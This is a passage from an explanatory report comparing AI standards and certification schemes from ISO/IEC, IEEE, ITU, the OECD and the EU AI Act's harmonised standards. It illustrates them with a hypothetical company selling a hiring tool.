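A certificate issued to the Danish company Auditdata covers its use of AI to support software development, consulting and internal processes. It "does not authorize the labeling of products, processes and services", so a customer cannot treat it as approval of the company's software. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) contrasts 42001 with a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer that contains detailed criteria for the technical characteristics of an individual system.

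CertifAIEd's product certification covers a particular AI system. IEEE divides it into four phases:

1. **Enquiry:** the company and IEEE-authorised experts agree on the system's ethical scope, complexity and impact.
2. **Ethics profiling:** they assess its ethical risks and decide which criteria are relevant.
3. **Assessment:** assessors compare the system and the company's evidence with those criteria.
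4. **Certification:** a system that meets the criteria receives the CertifAIEd mark.

IEEE's criteria cover transparency, accountability, privacy and algorithmic bias, but an assessment can use any subset of them. Two products with the same mark may therefore have met different criteria, so a buyer of hiring software should check that bias was one of them.

The first real-world test involved an AI application at Wiener Stadtwerke, a utility and transport company owned by the City of Vienna. According to slides published by Digital Austria (2022), the main result was a "Case for Ethics" of about 150 pages. The evidence included system architecture and data analysis as well as organisation charts, role definitions and meeting minutes.

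That list makes the contrast with 42001 less sharp, because CertifAIEd assesses a product partly by checking how people managed its design. Soler Garrido and colleagues found that the early bias criteria put more weight on governance than on technical tests, and they asked for more guidance on metrics and thresholds. A company that uses 42001 could probably reuse its policies, role descriptions and risk records for CertifAIEd, but it would still need evidence about the product itself.

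IEEE also certifies people. Applicants need at least a year's professional experience with AI, a course and an exam, and the credential lasts three years. It is evidence of a person's training but not of whether their employer's product is fair.

It is hard to compare how widely companies use the schemes. The ISO Survey first included 42001 in its 2025 edition, which counts certificates valid at the end of that year. *ISO Survey 2025* (2026), an announcement by Global ACI, the international association of accreditation bodies, gives no separate number for 42001 in its headline figures. Those figures are for older standards, led by ISO 9001 on quality management with 1,611,729 certificates. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for language model applications, reports that evidence on the adoption of 42001 remains thin because accredited certification began only in 2024–2025.

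IEEE's public registry of professionals certified under CertifAIEd has about 200 names. IEEE keeps a separate product registry but gives no total on the programme's page.

### Where ITU's work is distinct

ITU's work on AI inside telecoms networks overlaps little with the other documents compared here. Recommendation Y.3172 divides machine learning in a network into standard parts, including a data source, a model, a component that applies the operator's policies to the model's output, and the equipment that acts on it. It also includes a "sandbox", where an operator can train and test a model before using it on live traffic. Recommendation Y.3173 provides a scale for how much of the running of a network AI has taken over from people. SC 42's general standards and IEEE's 7000 series don't cover networks in this detail.

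The boundary is less clear for AI agents, systems that can act on a person's behalf. *New ITU initiative to build trust in AI behaviour and identity* (Davison, 2026) reports that ITU launched a focus group in July on trust and identity for people and agents. ITU scheduled the group's first meeting for November in Paris and its second for January 2027 in Geneva.

Some of the planned work suits ITU well. An agent that makes a payment must be able to prove who it is acting for, and the focus group reports to Study Group 17, ITU's security group. Study Group 17 is responsible for X.509, the standard for the digital certificates that web browsers use to check a site's identity.

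Other planned outputs are closer to existing work. The focus group wants to develop common terms, although SC 42 already has ISO/IEC 22989. It also plans models for checking that agents remain trustworthy throughout their life cycle. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists an SC 42 standard on AI life cycle processes, ISO/IEC 5338, and IEEE has a project on trustworthy agentic AI in businesses, P7022. The group also plans a roadmap to coordinate standards work, which could limit duplication. The overlap is only a possibility for now because the group's plans are not yet standards.

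ITU's interest in AI extends beyond agents, and well beyond telecoms. Davison lists earlier ITU focus groups on health, agriculture and self-driving cars. Health is also a subject of SC 42's joint work with another ISO committee.

### A company selling a hiring tool

Consider a company whose software ranks job applicants for employers. These are the main documents it might use:

| Step | OECD | ISO/IEC | IEEE | ITU |
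|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify who could be harmed | Principle on human rights and fairness | 42001 requires an impact assessment; 42005 gives guidance | 7000 and 7003 | Nothing specific |
| Manage risks | Accountability principle | 42001 and 23894 | 7000 | Nothing specific |
| Check data and results for bias | Fairness, but no test | 5259 series, TR 24027, TS 12791 | 7003 | Nothing specific |
| Inform employers and applicants | Transparency principle | 12792 and TS 6254 | 7001 | Nothing specific |
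| Get an outside assessment | None | 42001 certificate for the company | CertifAIEd mark for the tool | None |

The documents overlap most in the first two steps. Under both the ISO/IEC and IEEE documents, the company has to work out whom the tool affects, record what could go wrong and decide what to do about it. It could keep one list of affected groups and one risk register for both. IEEE 7000 also has the company turn those concerns into product requirements, while ISO/IEC 42001 adds audits and management reviews. The OECD's principles set broad aims for the same work but add little procedure.

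Some documents are less relevant to the hiring tool than their subjects suggest. IEEE 7005, on employers' handling of staff data, applies mainly to the company's customers. IEEE 7010, on well-being, uses hiring as one of its examples, but Soler Garrido and colleagues judged it better suited to measuring broad trends than the effects of individual products, so it would be of little help to a single rejected applicant. ITU's work includes almost nothing relevant to a tool that only ranks CVs. That could change if the tool became an agent that contacted applicants and arranged interviews, because applicants would then need to know whom it represented.

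The outside assessments also give a buyer different evidence. G-P (2026), which sells AI-driven hiring services, announced in June that it had obtained a 42001 certificate. An employer that wants evidence about a particular ranking tool would still need a product assessment that covers bias, or to run its own tests.

A company that used all these documents would still have to decide what counts as fair. Suppose its tool shortlists 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. These rates are unequal, so the tool fails a measure called demographic parity. But if 60 of the men and 40 of the women were qualified, and everyone shortlisted was qualified, the tool picked half the qualified applicants in each group and so passes another measure, equality of opportunity.

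TR 24027 describes both measures, and IEEE 7003 would require the company to justify the one it chose. Neither document specifies which measure to use, so an employer's contract or a country's discrimination law may have to.

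## Whether cooperation works, and whose standards the law recognises

Cooperation between these bodies ranges from publishing a joint text to appearing together at a summit. It reduces competition only if it changes what they write, because two committees can have a good relationship and still produce separate standards on the same subject.

### One text under three names

The strongest example is IEEE 7000, the standard on ethical concerns in system design. In November 2022 it also became an ISO and IEC standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. According to the foreword of ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), this happened through a "fast-track procedure" in a cooperation agreement between ISO and IEEE. It works roughly like this:

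1. IEEE writes and approves the standard by its own rules. For 7000, individual members of IEEE SA voted on the text, and the board approved it on 16 June 2021.
2. IEEE submits the finished text, so no ISO or IEC committee has to draft anything.
3. National bodies vote on it as a draft international standard.
4. If they approve it, ISO and IEC publish it with a new cover and number.

ISO and IEC published the text 14 months after IEEE did, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 took about four years. IEEE had already spent more than five years on the text, so the comparison makes the fast track look quicker than it is. The fast track mainly saves a second round of drafting. The ISO/IEC edition reprints IEEE's text, including its title page and disclaimers.

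SC 7, the committee for software and systems engineering, adopted IEEE 7000. This makes sense, because the standard applies to the design of any system and SC 7 already shares many standards with IEEE. But the closest cooperation on AI ethics happened outside SC 42, the AI committee. SC 42 is now writing its own guidance on societal and ethical concerns, ISO/IEC 22443.

Shared texts seem rare in AI standards. IEEE 7000 appears to be the only standard in its series with an ISO/IEC edition. Portail Qualité selects 24 SC 42 standards and series, published or in progress, and lists none of them with an IEEE or ITU number, though a shared text could exist outside that selection.

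ISO, IEC and ITU can share a text. Their engineers wrote the video compression standard H.264 together, and ITU and ISO/IEC publish it under their own numbers. Devices had to be compatible, as with mobile phones, but the pressure for compatibility is weaker in AI.

### Liaison and joint working groups

IEEE, ITU and the OECD all have liaisons with SC 42, a weaker arrangement because liaisons have no vote. The committee had more than 85 liaisons in September 2025, about 13% more than a year earlier, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1. Twenty-three were in Category A and three in Category C. Most of the others are presumably ISO and IEC committees.

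Liaison can still lead to new work. The OECD proposed a project that is now part of SC 42's programme, though the business plan doesn't name it. The project may be ISO/IEC 25870, which covers the data that AI incident reports should contain, since the OECD published its own incident reporting framework in February 2025. If so, the OECD helped start a standard on a subject that the two bodies could easily have worked on separately.

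SC 42 has six active joint working groups, in each of which its experts write drafts with experts from another ISO or IEC committee. The groups cover testing, health informatics, functional safety, natural language processing, certification schemes and financial services. IEEE and ITU have no joint working group with SC 42, so they mostly respond to drafts written by others.

SC 42 works more closely with JTC 21, the European committee for AI standards. It has set up a group for this purpose, and the business plan includes a joint ballot with JTC 21 and an IEC committee on the functional safety of AI systems. JTC 21 writes the standards that support the EU AI Act, so both sides have good reason to avoid conflicting texts.

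### A database, reports and a joint statement

ISO, IEC and ITU also run joint programmes through the World Standards Cooperation, a partnership that does not include IEEE. The most useful result so far is probably ITU's *AI Standards Exchange Database*, a free catalogue that had over 700 entries in July 2025 and more than 870 by mid-2026. The entries include standards and technical reports, published or under development. Users can search by industry or by the human activity that an AI system automates.

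IEEE takes part in the database even though it is outside the partnership. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* lists documents from IEEE and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) among the database's contents, and other standards bodies can ask to add theirs. ITU expects the database to help the bodies coordinate their work, and it could, because a committee can look for similar projects before starting one. But the database only lists and classifies documents. No committee has to search it, or drop a project if it finds another on the same subject.

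A second programme covers multimedia authenticity, meaning ways to show where an image or video came from and whether anyone has altered it. In July 2025 the collaboration published a policy paper and a technical paper that maps existing standards on subjects such as watermarks and records of a file's origin. Committees can use the map to find gaps, but they still have to write the missing standards.

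The most prominent joint commitment is the Seoul Statement of 2 December 2025, issued at a summit that expected more than 300 participants from 65 countries. In ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025), the three bodies promised to:

- include "socio-technical dimensions" in standards, meaning how people and institutions use a technology as well as how it works
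- deepen their understanding of how standards and human rights affect each other
- strengthen an inclusive community of people who develop and apply AI standards
- work more closely with companies and governments on AI training and skills

ISO, IEC and ITU could keep all four of these promises without adopting one another's texts, dividing up subjects or stopping duplicate projects.

A year later, there is little public evidence that the statement has changed much. IEC's *Advancing technology responsibly* lists the summit and its "shared commitment" in a summary of IEC's impact, which treats the promise itself as a result. In *AI for Good 2026*, Seizo Onoe, who directs ITU's standardisation bureau, described a roundtable of ministers, industry leaders and academics at that year's AI for Good summit. The roundtable fits the promise of an inclusive community, but ITU was already holding such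 meetings before the Seoul summit.

The three bodies do not appear to have held another AI standards summit in 2026, and sources disagree on how many there have been. IEC and techUK, a British technology trade association, call Seoul the first, while The Auditor Online quotes Onoe describing an October 2024 event in New Delhi as the "first edition". The most likely explanation is that New Delhi was a launch event, since ANSI's *Advancing AI Standards Collaboration* (2024) reported that month that the three bodies had announced the Seoul summit.

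### Separate projects on the same subject

This cooperation has not prevented IEEE and SC 42 from working on separate standards for, for example, nudging, the use of AI to steer people's choices. IEEE has a draft standard, P7008, and SC 42 is developing ISO/IEC 25029 on "AI-enhanced nudging". IEEE's liaison status gives it access to SC 42's drafts, but that did not lead to a joint project.

Each body also has reasons to start its own standard. A country that wants a say in the rules on nudging can vote on the text from ISO/IEC's SC 42 but not on IEEE's. An engineer who has spent years on P7008, IEEE's nudging project, has little reason to hand the subject to a committee where only national bodies vote.

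Successful cooperation is harder to see, since nobody publishes a list of projects that a committee dropped after talking to another body. The two nudging standards may also suit different readers. So the evidence shows that liaison and the database don't reliably stop two bodies from working on the same subject, but it doesn't show that they achieve nothing.

### How EU law favours some standards

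Companies can choose freely among voluntary standards until a law favours some of them. The EU AI Act favours harmonised standards. A provider whose high-risk AI system conforms to one gets a "presumption of conformity" with the legal requirements that the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that public authorities then have to prove that the system does not comply. A provider may use an IEEE standard instead, but it has to show that doing so is enough to meet the requirements.

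A standard normally gets this status in five steps:

1. The Commission asks the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for a standard on a particular legal requirement.
2. JTC 21, their joint committee for AI, writes a draft. Experts join through their national bodies, and Commission officials attend meetings but do not draft.
3. The draft goes out for public comment in an "enquiry", followed by a formal vote.
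4. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, and the Commission checks it against the Act.
5. The Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which creates the presumption.

ISO and IEC texts have an easier route into this system than IEEE's. Under the Vienna Agreement between CEN and ISO, and the Frankfurt Agreement between CENELEC and IEC, the European bodies can adopt an international standard in full. The Commission also prefers international standards where they fit the law, and IEEE is not an international standards body under EU rules. JTC 21 may still consider IEEE texts, as it may those of "other relevant organisations", but the two agreements cover an IEEE text only if ISO and IEC adopt it first, as they did with IEEE 7000.

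JTC 21 is using this route for some SC 42 work. *AI Agents Under EU Law* lists two SC 42 drafts, on logging and on evaluating language systems, among the standards that will support the Act. None of the JTC 21 documents listed by Portail Qualité carries IEEE's name, although the Joint Research Centre suggested in 2023 that IEEE's work could fill gaps.

ISO and IEC also face some difficulty with this route. SC 42's business plan lists the "applicability" of the Vienna and Frankfurt agreements among its challenges for 2024, and discussions were continuing a year later.

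### Why ISO/IEC 42001 is not enough

Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. ISO/IEC 42001 was the obvious candidate for adoption, but the Commission decided that the standard's goals and definitions did not match the requirement and asked for a new European standard, EN 18286.

*AI Agents Under EU Law*, written in April 2026 when EN 18286 was still a draft (prEN 18286), gives a deeper reason: the European text is about managing risk to people outside the company. The paper overstates the contrast with ISO/IEC 42001, but the two standards do set different requirements for a company.

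The draft of EN 18286 required a provider to identify every legal requirement that applied to each of its AI systems, choose a way to meet it, monitor systems after selling them and report serious incidents. 42001 lets a company set its own scope and risk criteria, so a company could hold a certificate for its internal use of AI and have no procedure for reporting harm caused by the hiring tool it sells. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* warns that a 42001 certificate does not automatically mean compliance with the Act.

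A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can still adapt much of its existing work, just as a medical device maker can build on the quality system it has for other laws.

### One recognised standard so far

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's decision citing it appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it says "This standard changes everything". EN 18286 covers how a provider manages quality, and the provider must still show that the system itself meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight.

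The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated on 21 October 2026, describes the other requested standards as still under development. The table pairs the main European documents with international ones on similar subjects:

| Subject | European document | Status in October 2026 | Related international documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited in the Official Journal | ISO/IEC 42001 |
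| Risk management | prEN 18228 | In development | ISO/IEC 23894, IEEE 7000 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | In development | ISO/IEC 24970 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development | ISO/IEC 12792, IEEE 7001 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development | ISO/IEC 42105 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development | ISO/IEC 27090 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development | ISO/IEC TS 12791, IEEE 7003 |
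| Data quality | prEN 18284 | In development | ISO/IEC 5259 series |

European law has therefore added a third set of documents to those of ISO/IEC and IEEE. For a company that sells worldwide, this may cause more duplication than competition between the international bodies does. Cybersecurity is the clearest case, because ETSI also has a baseline standard. *AI Agents Under EU Law* found no published guide to how the requirements of the ISO/IEC, CEN-CENELEC and ETSI documents correspond, so a company has to work that out itself.

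The European standards are also very late. The Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which it later extended to August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines. Partly because of this delay, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with listed uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

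To catch up, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to skip the formal vote on some drafts if the enquiry result was positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as exceptional and temporary. JTC 21 will address comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. This saves time, but companies may have to follow a text with known problems until the revision comes out.

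Outsiders also have trouble seeing how JTC 21 reaches its decisions. A complainant told the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, that the public cannot read the agendas and minutes of JTC 21 and its working groups. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho took up the issue with the Commission on 27 November, according to the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Secrecy matters more in JTC 21 than in an ordinary standards committee because harmonised standards form part of EU law.

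By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. It points their providers to a voluntary Code of Practice, which does not create a presumption of conformity.

The company with the hiring tool has until December 2027 to comply. For now, it can use EN 18286 to get a presumption of conformity for its quality management system. If the standards on bias, data and human oversight are not ready in time, it will have to show for itself that the tool complies, and could use ISO/IEC and IEEE documents as evidence.
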